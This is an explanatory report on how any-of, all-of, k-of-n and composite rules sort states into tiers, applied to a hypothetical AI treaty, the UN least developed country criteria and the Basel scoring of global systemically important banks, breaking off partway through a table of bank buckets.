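# Any-of, all-of and composite rules for sorting states into treaty tiers

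## What a combination rule is and how it changes who is caught

A combination rule is the part of a classification scheme that turns several measurements into a single classification. Many international regimes sort countries, banks, companies or technologies into classes and attach duties or benefits to each class. Most use several *indicators*, measured quantities such as income per head or installed computing power, and set a *threshold* for each, the value at which the indicator counts as met. Candidates often meet some thresholds and miss others, and the combination rule determines how they are classified. A treaty that placed states in *tiers* according to their AI capability, with the same obligations for every state in a tier, would need such a rule too.

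Two regimes can use the same indicators and thresholds and still classify candidates differently if they combine the indicators by different rules. Economists who study poverty, statisticians who study medical tests and decision theorists who study sorting have all worked on this problem, mostly under different names.

### Why one indicator is rarely enough

Regimes usually target something that nobody can measure directly, such as poverty or danger, so they rely on a related measure that will sometimes mislead. Existing AI rules, for example, usually set a threshold on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring training compute, that developers can estimate it before they build the model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify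 it. It also notes that models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep making old thresholds obsolete, and that training compute doesn't show how widely people use a model. The report advises against using training compute alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that computation has been moving out of the initial training phase and into reinforcement learning and the running of finished models, so a threshold on initial training alone misses more than it used to.

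*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that statistics on how people use a model after its release might track risk well, but they are hard to collect. A regime that cannot find one quantity that is easy to measure and tracks risk well may use several, in the hope that they fail in different cases.

Thresholds will still sometimes impose heavy duties on a harmless candidate (a false positive) or leave a dangerous one with too little scrutiny (a false negative). *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that people differ in which error they are more willing to tolerate. The combination rule is one of the main ways a regime trades one error against the other, often implicitly.

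### The rules, applied to one invented state

A hypothetical treaty uses three indicators to decide which states belong in its top tier: a state's installed AI computing power, the size of its largest training run, and the number of its AI researchers. Each score is a percentage of the indicator's threshold, so a state meets the threshold at 100 or more. An invented state, Arvenia, scores 180 for computing power, 90 for its largest training run and 60 for researchers.

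Under an *any-of rule*, a state enters the tier if at least one indicator reaches its threshold, so Arvenia enters on its computing power alone. Under an *all-of rule*, every indicator must reach its threshold, so Arvenia stays out. Poverty economists call these the union and intersection approaches. Medical statisticians, according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call them "believe the positive" and "believe the negative", and lawyers call all-of criteria cumulative. A *k-of-n rule* requires at least k of the n indicators to reach their thresholds. Arvenia meets one of three, so a two-of-three rule leaves it out. A *composite score* is a weighted average of the indicators, which the regime compares with a single cut-off. An *override* lets one extreme value, or the judgement of some body, decide the case regardless of the main rule's result.

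| Rule | Condition for the top tier | Arvenia (180, 90, 60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any-of | At least one indicator at 100 | In |
| Two-of-three | At least two indicators at 100 | Out |
| All-of | All three indicators at 100 | Out |
| Composite score | Equal-weight average of at least 100 | In, with 110 |
| All-of with an override | All three at 100, or computing power at 150 | In |

The counting rules belong to one family, which *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (Belahcène, Labreuche and colleagues, 2017) describes using "sufficient coalitions". A sufficient coalition is a set of criteria that places a candidate in the higher class if the candidate satisfies all of them, and it must remain sufficient when more criteria are added. With three indicators, an any-of rule makes each single indicator sufficient, a two-of-three rule makes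 every pair sufficient, and an all-of rule makes only the full set sufficient.

A regime can also list which coalitions of criteria are sufficient, in a way that no simple count of criteria can reproduce. In an example from Belahcène and colleagues, a journalist grades cars on cost, acceleration, braking and road holding. A car is good if it does well on cost or acceleration, and also on braking or road holding. Three of his six cars do well on exactly two criteria. One does well on cost and road holding, and he grades it good. The other two each do well on both criteria in one pair and neither in the other, and he grades them average. Real regimes often nest any-of and all-of rules in a similar way.

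An override can also keep a candidate out, which decision theorists call a veto. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) analyses a sorting model in which a bad enough value on one criterion bars a candidate from the higher class, even when a sufficient set of criteria supports placing it there.

### Compensation, and what kind of average

Arvenia's composite score is (180 + 90 + 60) / 3 = 110. Arvenia misses two of the three thresholds but still clears the composite cut-off of 100, because its surplus of 80 on computing power outweighs its shortfalls of 10 and 40 on the other indicators. When a high value on one indicator offsets a low value on another, this is called *compensation*. Counting rules do not allow it. Under the two-of-three rule, Arvenia would remain outside the tier even if its computing power rose to 1,000.

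In an average, a weight works as an exchange rate. It sets how much of one indicator makes up for a given loss of another, as the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains. People who build composite scores usually think of a weight as the indicator's importance instead. Correlated indicators also cause double counting. If two of them measure nearly the same thing, that thing gets the sum of their weights.

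The type of mean determines how much a high value can compensate for a low one in a score. An arithmetic mean allows full compensation. The OECD handbook compares a country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to a country with four values of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, though living conditions in them would be very different. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. It still allows some compensation, but less. For Arvenia, switching to a geometric mean reverses the result, because the cube root of 180 × 90 × 60 is 99.1, just under the cut-off.

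The handbook notes that countries that want a high score but have a few weak indicators will prefer the arithmetic mean. When a tier imposes burdens, states have reason to want a low score instead. A state with indicator values of 300, 150 and 1 has an arithmetic mean of about 150 and a geometric mean of about 36, so a government that wanted to avoid the tier would favour the geometric mean and keep one indicator close to zero. If any indicator is zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other values are.

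A composite score also depends on the scale used for each indicator. Suppose the threshold for computing power is 10^20 operations per second and Arvenia has 1.8 × 10^20, or 180% of it. If the treaty's drafters count in orders of magnitude instead, as people in computing often do, Arvenia has 20.26 against a threshold of 20, or 101%. Its arithmetic mean drops from 110 to about 84, and it leaves the tier although nothing in the country has changed. An any-of, all-of or k-of-n rule gives the same answer on either scale, because it considers only which side of the threshold a value falls on. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster make this one of their main arguments for counting in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009), where they point out that a count remains meaningful even for indicators that have only an order, such as self-reported health. However, counting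 ignores how far a candidate lies above or below a threshold.

### How often each rule errs

The formulas for error rates come from medical statistics, because doctors face the same problem when they have several imperfect tests for one disease. An indicator's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of states belonging in a class that it catches. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of states not belonging in the class that it catches anyway. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) derives the error rates of combined tests of differing quality. The formulas become simple if all n indicators have the same s and f and err independently, meaning that among states that belong in the class, and likewise among those that do not, one indicator's reading carries no information about the others.

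An any-of rule misses a rightful member only if all n indicators miss it, which happens with probability (1 − s)^n. It therefore catches 1 − (1 − s)^n of them. An all-of rule needs every indicator to catch the candidate at once, so it catches s^n. For a k-of-n rule one adds up the chances that exactly k indicators catch the candidate, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. The chance for exactly j is C(n, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators out of n. Putting f in place of s gives the false positives. With three indicators, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, the results are these:

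| Rule | Formula for n = 3 | Rightful members caught | Others caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One indicator alone | s | 80% | 10% |
| Any-of | 1 − (1 − s)^3 | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two-of-three | 3s^2(1 − s) + s^3 | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All-of | s^3 | 51.2% | 0.1% |

An any-of rule catches more of the candidates that should be in a tier than an all-of rule does, but it also catches more of those that should stay out. A two-of-three rule does better than a single indicator on both counts, which is the strongest general argument for intermediate rules. The differences between the rules grow with more indicators. With five, an any-of rule catches 41% of the candidates that should stay out, and an all-of rule catches only 33% of those that should be in. A three-of-five rule catches 94.2% of those that should be in and 0.9% of those that should stay out.

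When few states belong in a tier, percentage error rates can hide how many of its members are there by mistake. Suppose 20 of 200 states truly belong in the top tier. The any-of rule would catch practically all 20 but also add about 49 of the other 180, so most of the tier's members would be there by mistake. Two-of-three would include about 18 rightful members and 5 wrong ones, and all-of would include about 10 rightful members and almost no wrong ones. Böttcher and colleagues find the same pattern for pairs of disease tests. Requiring both to be positive works better when few people have the disease, because false positives are then the main source of error, while the any-of rule works better when most people have it. A top tier of AI powers would presumably have few members, which counts against a plain any-of rule unless missing a rightful member is far worse than including a wrong one.

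The rules also differ in how many measurements they require. An inspector applying an all-of rule can stop at the first indicator a state does not meet, and one applying an any-of rule can stop at the first it meets. Among the same 200 states, the all-of rule would require a second measurement for about 34 and the any-of rule for about 166. Stopping early does not change any state's final classification.

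When indicators differ in accuracy, the best rule may not be one that treats them all alike. Böttcher and colleagues took the published accuracy of three Covid antigen tests and examined all 256 ways of turning three results into one diagnosis. Apart from the rules that call everyone sick or everyone healthy, four rules gave the best trade-offs between catching infections and avoiding false positives. One relied on a single test that had produced no false positives, and it caught 68.7% of infections. Another required a positive on either that test or both of the others, and it caught 84.6% with a false-positive rate of 0.003%. An any-of rule over two of the tests caught 92.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and an any-of rule over all three caught 97.5% with a rate of 1.3%. The all-of and two-of-three rules were not among the four. Any-of rules add few false positives here because each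 test rarely produces one. The calculation also assumes that the tests err independently, which is questionable.

### What happens when indicators agree

The choice of rule matters only to the extent that the indicators disagree. If three indicators always agree, any-of, two-of-three and all-of rules all catch the same 80% of rightful members and the same 10% of the others.

The movement between these extremes is easiest to follow with two indicators. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in French sheep, gives the formulas with a covariance term c, the amount by which the share of cases caught by both indicators exceeds what independence predicts. All-of catches s^2 + c and any-of catches 1 − (1 − s)^2 − c, so an increase in c raises the all-of rate and lowers the any-of rate by the same amount. For s = 0.8 and c =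 0, all-of catches 64% and any-of catches 96%. At the largest possible value, c = 0.16, both catch 80%.

Indicators' errors can also coincide less often than chance would predict, and the catch rates of all-of and any-of rules then differ more than they would if the errors were independent. If three indicators each catch 80%, an all-of rule could catch anywhere from 40% to 80%, by the bounds that Böttcher and colleagues set out, and an any-of rule anywhere from 80% to 100%. Even a two-of-three rule is no longer guaranteed to catch as much as a single indicator, since it catches only 70% if the misses always come in pairs.

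Measured dependence tends to lie between independence and complete overlap. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine rapid antibody tests on blood from confirmed Covid patients and from people sampled before the pandemic. Across the 36 possible pairs, both tests were positive on an infected person about 40% more often than they would be if the tests were independent. If two tests each catch 60% of infected people, this dependence means an all-of rule would catch about 51% instead of 36%, and an any-of rule about 69% instead of 84%. Indicators of national AI capability probably move together as well, since a state with many data centres is likely to train large models and employ many researchers. If so, the choice of rule would mainly affect states that score high on some indicators and low on others, such as Arvenia.

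### How far the rule moves real headcounts

The best evidence on real populations comes from poverty research. Alkire and Foster's article, published in its final form in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2011, uses what they call a dual cut-off. A person is deprived in a dimension if they fall below its threshold, and poor if they are deprived in at least k dimensions. Setting k at 1 gives the union approach, and setting it at the number of dimensions gives the intersection approach.

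One study of 19,752 adults in the 2000 Indonesian Family Life Survey counted three deprivations: household expenditure below 150,000 rupiah (30.1% of the sample), a body mass index under 18.5 (17.5%) and fewer than six years of schooling (36.4%). An any-of rule classes 57.7% of the adults as poor, a rule requiring at least two deprivations 22.5%, and an all-of rule 3.9%. If the three deprivations were independent, the figures would be about 63%, 19% and 2%, so they overlap more than they would by chance, but not much more.

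In an earlier version of the paper, Alkire and Foster used eight dimensions for 19,397 adults from the same survey, adding cooking fuel, drinking water, sanitation, sewage and solid waste. Between 17% and 44% of the sample fell short in each dimension.

| Deprivations required (of 8) | Share of adults counted as poor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (any-of) | 83.2% |
| 2 | 65.9% |
| 3 | 50.2% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
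| 5 | 20.8% |
| 6 | 10.2% |
| 7 | 3.4% |
| 8 (all-of) | 0.5% |

Changing only the combination rule, with the same people and thresholds, moves the headcount from five in six to one in two hundred. No two dimensions had a rank correlation above 0.4, but even this modest correlation greatly increased the number of people with all eight deprivations. The survey contained 97 such people, whereas two or three would be expected if the dimensions were independent.

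The rule can change the make-up of a class as well as its size. Of 45,884 adults in the United States assessed on income, health, health insurance and schooling, 40.2% were deprived in at least one, 16.4% in at least two and 0.4% in all four. Hispanic adults made up 37.5% of those counted as poor by income alone and 46.6% when the rule required at least two of the four deprivations, while the share of African Americans fell from 20.0% to 16.0%.

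Official statistics show a similar spread. The EU counts people as at risk of poverty or social exclusion if their household meets at least one of three criteria: low income, severe material and social deprivation, or very little paid work. Dumitrescu's *Eurostat*, a news report on the EU's 2025 figures, put the total at 92.7 million. In 2023, 5.5 million people met all three criteria, according to The Brussels Times' *Poverty and social exclusion threaten over 20% of EU citizens*. An all-of rule would thus count only about 6% as many people.

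There is no independent list of the truly poor to check these figures against, so they can't show which headcount is right. Alkire and Foster argue instead from what the dimensions mean. If a person must have enough in every dimension to escape poverty, any-of is the natural rule, and they would use it where each deprivation is a grave human rights abuse and the data are reliable. But with many dimensions, any-of counts most of the population as poor, including people whose single shortfall has some cause other than poverty. All-of would be right if having enough in one dimension kept a person out of poverty. Otherwise its results are hard to defend. For example, it classes a healthy person who lacks everything else as not poor. According to *Counting Approaches*, applied work has mostly used any-of or an intermediate rule, and rarely all-of.

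Alkire and Foster also allow a more practical method: choosing k so that the class is a size the budget can cover. Treaty negotiators may well do the same, choosing a rule by looking at which states it would catch. The advice to test nearby values of k before settling on one is quite relevant to them.

### Entering and leaving

A rule for entering a class is also the rule for leaving it, unless the regime provides otherwise. If membership requires all three indicators, a member stops qualifying when it drops below any one threshold, so exit follows an any-of rule. Alkire and Foster note this consequence for the intersection approach, under which a person who clears one cut-off stops being poor. A state that entered under an any-of rule can leave only when every indicator is below its threshold. In general, a class that requires k of n indicators loses a member once n − k + 1 of them fall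 short. Under a two-of-three rule, a state enters when two indicators meet their thresholds and leaves when two fall short.

The combination rule affects how stable membership is. Suppose a member is slightly above all three thresholds, and each indicator has an independent 10% chance of falling below its threshold within the year. The member then has a 27.1% chance of dropping out under an all-of rule, 2.8% under two-of-three and 0.1% under any-of. These are the same figures as in the false-positive column above, in reverse order, because the calculation is the same.

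An all-of rule also affects incentives, because a member leaves the class once it stops meeting any one criterion. If the class carries burdens, a government will naturally choose whichever indicator is easiest to lower or disguise. If it carries benefits, a member can lose them by improving on one indicator while still badly off on the others. To avoid both results, a regime needs a separate rule for leaving, with a different number of indicators, different thresholds or a waiting period.

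## The UN least developed country category: all three criteria to enter, two of three to leave

The UN has kept a list of least developed countries since 1971, and it combines its three criteria by one rule for joining the list and another for leaving it. The list rests on General Assembly resolutions, not on a treaty. Listed countries get trade and aid benefits that other developing countries do not, including duty-free access to many export markets. Every three years the Committee for Development Policy, an independent advisory body, applies the criteria to all countries in developing regions. It sends recommendations to the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly makes the final decision.

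According to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023), a country can join the category only if it meets all three criteria at a single review and its government consents. To leave, it must meet the exit thresholds for at least two criteria at two consecutive reviews. People often describe the criteria as a two-of-three rule, which is true only of leaving. Governments can refuse membership because the category exists to help them. A tier that imposed duties could hardly give candidates the same choice.

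### What goes into the three criteria

The income criterion is gross national income per head in US dollars, averaged over three years. The other two criteria are composite scores.

The *human assets index* combines six indicators: under-five mortality, maternal mortality, stunting (poor growth in children caused by chronic malnutrition), adult literacy, completion of lower secondary school, and the balance between girls and boys in completing it. The *economic and environmental vulnerability index* combines eight. Four are economic: the share of agriculture in the economy, remoteness from markets, dependence on a few exports or buyers, and unstable export earnings. The other four are the share of people living on low-lying coasts, the share living in drylands, unstable farm output, and the number of disaster victims.

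The Committee converts each indicator to a score between 0 and 100 and takes the simple average within each index, so each indicator counts for one sixth of the human assets index and one eighth of the vulnerability index. A high score means strong human assets in the first index and high vulnerability in the second.

*The Least Developed Country Category* (2024), a set of profiles from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), gives Bangladesh six human assets scores: 88.6 for under-five mortality, 90.1 for maternal mortality, 52.2 for stunting, 66.5 for literacy, 67.6 for school completion and 100 for the balance between girls and boys. Their average is 77.5, which is comfortably above the exit threshold of 66 even though the stunting score is well below it. Within each index, a high score can therefore offset a low one, but the three criteria are counted separately.

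Averaging can give odd results. Bangladesh scores 55.6 for disaster victims, yet its overall vulnerability score of 21.9 was the lowest of all 45 members in 2024, partly because it has no drylands and its export earnings are stable. The economist Patrick Guillaumont gives another example in *Reforming the criteria for identifying Least Developed Countries* (2018). In 2012 the Committee added the coastal indicator, at the expense of one for small population, to capture the risks of climate change. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, and small arid countries threatened by global warming then came out as relatively less vulnerable than before.

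### The 2024 thresholds and what they did

| | To enter | To leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per head | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human assets index | 60 or less | 66 or more |
| Vulnerability index | 36 or more | 32 or less |
| Criteria required | All three | Any two |
| Income-only route | None | $3,912 or more |

The entry threshold for income is the three-year average of the World Bank's low-income line, and the exit threshold is 20% higher. The two indices have similar gaps between their entry and exit thresholds, so a small change in scores around one threshold does not immediately qualify a country to move the other way.

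The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Report on the twenty-sixth session* (2024) gives the scores of all 45 members at the time, which makes it possible to see how much the exit rule matters. With the thresholds held fixed, the number of members eligible at that single review would have been:

| Exit rule | Members eligible (of 45) |
| --- | --- |
| Any one criterion | 24 |
| Any two criteria (the actual rule) | 15 |
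| Two criteria, one of which must be vulnerability | 8 |
| All three criteria | 4 |

Some critics have wanted something close to the rule that makes the vulnerability criterion compulsory. Guillaumont recounts that the countries the Committee proposed for exit were mostly small, often islands, and highly vulnerable. They qualified on income and human assets, so their vulnerability scores did not prevent their exit. Requiring the vulnerability criterion would have made seven of the fifteen ineligible to leave.

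No country outside the list met all three entry criteria in 2024.

### Real countries under the rule

These are the 2024 scores of seven members, with their position at the time of the review.

| Country | Income | Human assets | Vulnerability | Exit criteria met | Position in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | $2,684 | 77.5 | 21.9 | 3 | Due to leave in 2026 |
| Nepal | $1,300 | 76.3 | 29.7 | 2 | Due to leave in 2026 |
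| Solomon Islands | $2,281 | 79.4 | 49.6 | 2 | Due to leave in 2027 |
| Senegal | $1,558 | 66.7 | 42.3 | 2 | Committee recommended exit |
| Comoros | $1,603 | 68.7 | 37.0 | 2 | Committee postponed its decision |
| Tuvalu | $6,830 | 92.9 | 50.8 | 2 | Council undecided since 2012 |
| Angola | $2,027 | 55.2 | 38.5 | 1 | Committee halted the exit process |

Solomon Islands meets the exit criteria for income and human assets but falls far short on vulnerability. Its vulnerability score is 49.6, well above the exit ceiling of 32 and even the 36 at which a country counts as vulnerable enough to join. Counting the criteria a country meets doesn't account for the size of such gaps, and the Committee tries to correct for that. It will not recommend exit for a country that is highly vulnerable, has very low human assets or has a low income unless the country meets the other two criteria by a sufficiently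 high margin. Solomon Islands does, with income 75% above the exit threshold and a human assets score 13 points above its threshold.

Under this practice, a very bad score on one criterion raises the scores a country needs on the other two, which brings some compensation back into a counting rule. But the 2023 review gives no figure for a sufficient margin, and the Committee's 2024 decisions are hard to derive from the scores alone. It recommended Djibouti for graduation even though the country had the second-highest vulnerability score in the category and cleared the human assets threshold by only 0.9 points.

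The Committee treats meeting the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for leaving the category, and it also considers a country study, additional indicators and the government's views. The Comoros had a higher income, a better human assets score and lower vulnerability than Senegal, yet the Committee recommended that Senegal leave and postponed its decision on the Comoros. The governments' wishes seem to be the main reason. Senegal's government was strongly committed to leaving, while the government of the Comoros confirmed the Committee's doubts about whether the country's progress would last. The Committee also postponed a decision on Myanmar, which met all three criteria, because the data did not yet reflect the damage since the 2021 military takeover.

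### Leaving on income alone

A country can also become eligible to leave if its income is high enough, even if it fails both the human assets and vulnerability criteria. When the UN added this rule in 2005, it set the income required at twice the ordinary exit threshold. That amount was $2,444 at the 2021 review, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *LDC profile Bangladesh*. In 2023 the Committee raised the requirement to three times the threshold. (The published figure for 2024 is $3,912, although three times the ordinary threshold of $1,306 is $3,918.) The Committee also limited the rule to countries that fail the other criteria for reasons other than structural causes outside their control.

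Angola, an oil exporter, became eligible to leave on income alone, and its case shows the risk of relying on one number. Its income per head fell for several years, and by 2024 it was about half the income-only line and also below the old line of twice the threshold. Its human assets and vulnerability scores did not support leaving either, because both were still poor enough to meet the thresholds for entry. The Committee concluded that Angola would have to start the process again once it met the criteria at a future review.

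Raising the income-only line from two to three times the exit threshold did not change any other country's eligibility in 2024. Bangladesh, Kiribati, Djibouti and Tuvalu had incomes above the old line, and only Tuvalu was above the new one, but all four already qualified to leave on income and human assets.

### Guillaumont's objection

Some countries on the list would not qualify to join it today but do not qualify to leave it either. Guillaumont, who heads the French development foundation Ferdi, thinks these countries have made the category incoherent.

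His argument starts from the reason for the all-of rule, which is that the UN created the category for poor countries kept from growing by a combination of low human capital and a weak economic structure. If only the combination traps a country, one that has clearly overcome either handicap is no longer trapped and should be able to leave. But when the UN introduced exit criteria in 1991, it let countries leave only once they had stopped meeting two of the three criteria, to reduce the risk that they would leave too early.

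After the 2018 review, by Guillaumont's count, only 16 of the 47 members still met the entry criteria and 9 met the exit criteria. The other 22 met neither set, up from 11 in 2000. He adds that for a long time some countries outside the list also met neither, so membership depended partly on when a country was first assessed. In the 2024 data, for example, Zambia has an income of $1,113 and a human assets score of 71.4. It would fail two of the three entry criteria if it applied now, but it meets only one exit criterion.

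The group of members that meet neither the entry rule nor the exit rule has shrunk somewhat since 2018. Guillaumont counts 20 of 46 in a later presentation, *The Rationale of the Least Developed Countries Category over Half a Century*. On the 2024 scores, 12 of the 45 members met all the entry thresholds, 15 met the exit rule and 18, still a large share, met neither. These counts are not strictly comparable because the Committee has changed both the indicators and the thresholds.

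Guillaumont calls the margins between entry and exit thresholds a minor asymmetry and the need to meet two criteria to leave the major one, which he blames for the growth of the group. In 2024 the two asymmetries mattered about equally. Nine of the 18 countries, including Haiti, Togo and Zambia, met one exit threshold and would have qualified to leave if one were enough. The other nine, including Madagascar, Malawi and Yemen, no longer qualified for entry but met none of the exit thresholds.

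### Merging the two handicaps

Guillaumont's main proposal is to combine human assets and vulnerability into a single index of structural handicap. A country would enter the category if it had both a low income and a high handicap, and leave once it had overcome both by a margin. It could also leave on income alone, at twice the ordinary threshold. The index would be a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squares, which gives more weight to the worse of the two handicaps. Good schools and hospitals therefore could not easily offset an extreme vulnerability.

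Tuvalu's 2024 scores give a rough idea of how this would work. Subtracting its human assets score from 100 gives a handicap of 7.1, and its vulnerability handicap is 50.8. Combining the present exit thresholds of 66 for human assets and 32 for vulnerability in the same way gives a cut-off of 33. Tuvalu would pass on the arithmetic mean of its handicaps (29.0) but fail on the quadratic mean (36.3). Guillaumont got the same result for Tuvalu and Kiribati from the 2018 data, though both would still have been eligible to leave on income alone.

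Under this rough version, with an entry cut-off of 38 derived in the same way, 20 of the 45 members meet the entry rule instead of 12. That fits his finding that the reform would raise this number. But only 8 could leave instead of 15, and 17 would still fall between the entry and exit rules, compared with 18 now. The result is sensitive to the cut-offs, and he might well choose different ones. Still, the proposal looks more effective at keeping vulnerable countries on the list than at closing the gap he complains about.

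He also suggests going further and averaging all three criteria, again quadratically, into one index with one entry and one exit threshold. In a tentative test on the 2018 data, Tuvalu could still leave under this rule and Kiribati clearly could not. The number of criteria a country meets would no longer matter, and income could make up for part of its handicap.

### Why the Committee is cautious

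The UN Committee for Development Policy kept the structure of the criteria in its 2023 review. Its main concern is that countries will leave the category and then fall back. In *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025), the Committee undertakes to recommend graduation, the UN's word for leaving, for any country that meets the exit rule twice, unless there is a significant risk that the country will soon stop meeting it. The Committee points to armed conflict, climate change, protectionism and the prospect of large cuts in aid.

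The record gives this concern some support. Of the 16 members that met the exit rule in 2021, three (Angola, Timor-Leste and Zambia) no longer did in 2024. Not every reversal was large, since Timor-Leste missed the human assets threshold by 0.4 points, but three out of 16 in one review cycle is a lot for criteria meant to capture long-term progress.

Leaving too early is also hard to undo, because a country whose situation worsens afterwards has to meet all three entry criteria to return. In 2025 the Committee proposed a readmission procedure for countries that stop meeting the exit criteria within nine years of leaving. If the UN adopted it, a mistaken exit would be easier to reverse, which would weaken the case for requiring two criteria to leave.

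The Committee shares part of Guillaumont's worry. It recommended Tuvalu for exit in 2012 and Kiribati in 2018, but the Economic and Social Council has repeatedly put off a decision on both. In its 2024 report, the Committee warned that keeping countries on the list long after they stop resembling the other members damages the category's credibility. It argued that they need a different kind of help for their extreme exposure to climate change.

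### The 2026 extensions

Bangladesh is the clearest test of how much the criteria matter when a government wants to stay in the category. It met all three exit criteria at the 2018 and 2021 reviews, and the UN scheduled its exit for 2024, then postponed it to November 2026 because of the pandemic. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Enhanced monitoring of countries that are graduating or have graduated* (2025) reports an income of $2,899, more than twice the exit threshold, and scores of 77.8 for human assets and 22.1 for vulnerability. Nepal, which had qualified to leave without meeting the income criterion, met all three for the first time in 2025, with an income of $1,404 and scores of 77.6 for human assets and 29.0 for vulnerability.

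In February 2026 Bangladesh's government asked to delay its graduation by three years, and the Committee assessed the request in May. *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* (2026), an analysis by the Bangladeshi consultancy LightCastle Partners, reports the Committee's finding that the country still met all three criteria for leaving "by wide margins", with an income of $2,921 against a threshold that had risen to $1,346, a human assets score of 79.4 and a vulnerability score of 23.7. The government's reasons included the war in Iran, which threatened its gas imports, and trouble in its banks, neither of which the three criteria measure directly. The Committee had already considered some of the shocks on the government's list in 2024 and decided that they did not justify a further delay.

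According to the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status*, the Committee this time accepted an extension as appropriate, provided that Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms. But the Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quotes the Committee's assessment as preferring an extension shorter than the full three years, because a country so far past the thresholds would otherwise wait longer for the benefits of leaving. The Committee also noted that three years was in line with all five previous extensions. Nepal made its own request in May, and according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*, the Committee supported an extension if Nepal tied it to a clear plan with deadlines.

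In July the Economic and Social Council took note of the Committee's conclusions and passed both cases to the General Assembly. At the end of October the Assembly gave Bangladesh until 24 November 2029, citing economic uncertainty, external shocks and persistent vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). It also gave Nepal three more years. The vote was unanimous, according to IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026).

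The Assembly only postponed the two countries' exits, and neither had to show that it no longer met the exit criteria. Bangladesh will leave at least eleven years after first meeting all three exit criteria, and it keeps its duty-free access to the European market during that time. The Committee's advice did not determine the length of the extension, and a government can bypass both the Committee and the Council. Prothom Alo's *LDC graduation deadline may be extended on condition on reforms* describes how Angola, some years earlier, took its request for more time directly to the Assembly and won it with Portugal's help.

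In practice, missing the thresholds does more to keep a country on the list than meeting them does to remove it. The Committee stopped Angola's exit when the country's income fell below the threshold. Bangladesh cleared every threshold by a wide margin, but its government could still obtain a delay, and no other member voted against the delay.

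## The Basel score for global banks: thirteen indicators averaged and cut into buckets

A *global systemically important bank*, or G-SIB, is one whose failure could seriously damage the world's financial system. Each year the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, scores large banks by averaging thirteen indicators. The score determines how much extra capital a bank must hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

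In the Basel method, only the average has a cut-off, so a bank can become a G-SIB through moderate scores on every indicator or a very high score on one. The UN's rule for least developed countries instead sets a threshold for each criterion and counts how many a country meets.

The method is an agreed standard that national regulators apply, not a treaty. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, publishes the list of G-SIBs. But its designation has no legal effect under French or European law, and the French supervisor has to make its own decision on each French bank (Araujo, Coffinet and El Fathi, *A specific regulatory framework for global systemically important banks*, 2023). National authorities also require the extra capital, in accordance with international standards (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list*,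 2025). The standard is a minimum, so a regulator may ask for more, as the US Federal Reserve does.

### From thirteen indicators to one score

The Basel Committee's current standard, *Global systemically important banks*, is meant to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. The Committee chose many indicators because systemic importance has many sides and because it considers an average of indicators simple and more robust than the available statistical models.

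The first step is to choose a sample of banks to represent the global banking sector. A bank enters the sample if it is one of the 75 largest by total exposures, if it was a G-SIB the year before, or if its national supervisor adds it. This is an any-of rule, but it determines only which banks have to submit data.

The thirteen indicators fall into five categories, each with a weight of 20%.

| Category | Indicators, with their weights in the overall score |
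| --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to other countries (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, liabilities to them, securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting of new shares and bonds (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
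| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges, assets with no observable market price, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

Substitutability has a confusing name, since a high score means that a bank's services would be *hard* to replace.

For each indicator, the Committee converts the bank's amount into euros, divides it by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000:

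indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / sample total

A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the sample total in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. Each category score is a weighted average of its indicator scores. The overall score is the simple average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number.

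Before that last step, the Committee caps the substitutability score at 500. It found in 2013 that this category was affecting the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. With the cap, substitutability can add at most 100 points to the overall score.

A bank scoring 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Committee sorts G-SIBs into *buckets*, bands of 100 points that each carry a fixed surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026, and 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) names the banks in the upper buckets.

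| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JP Morgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
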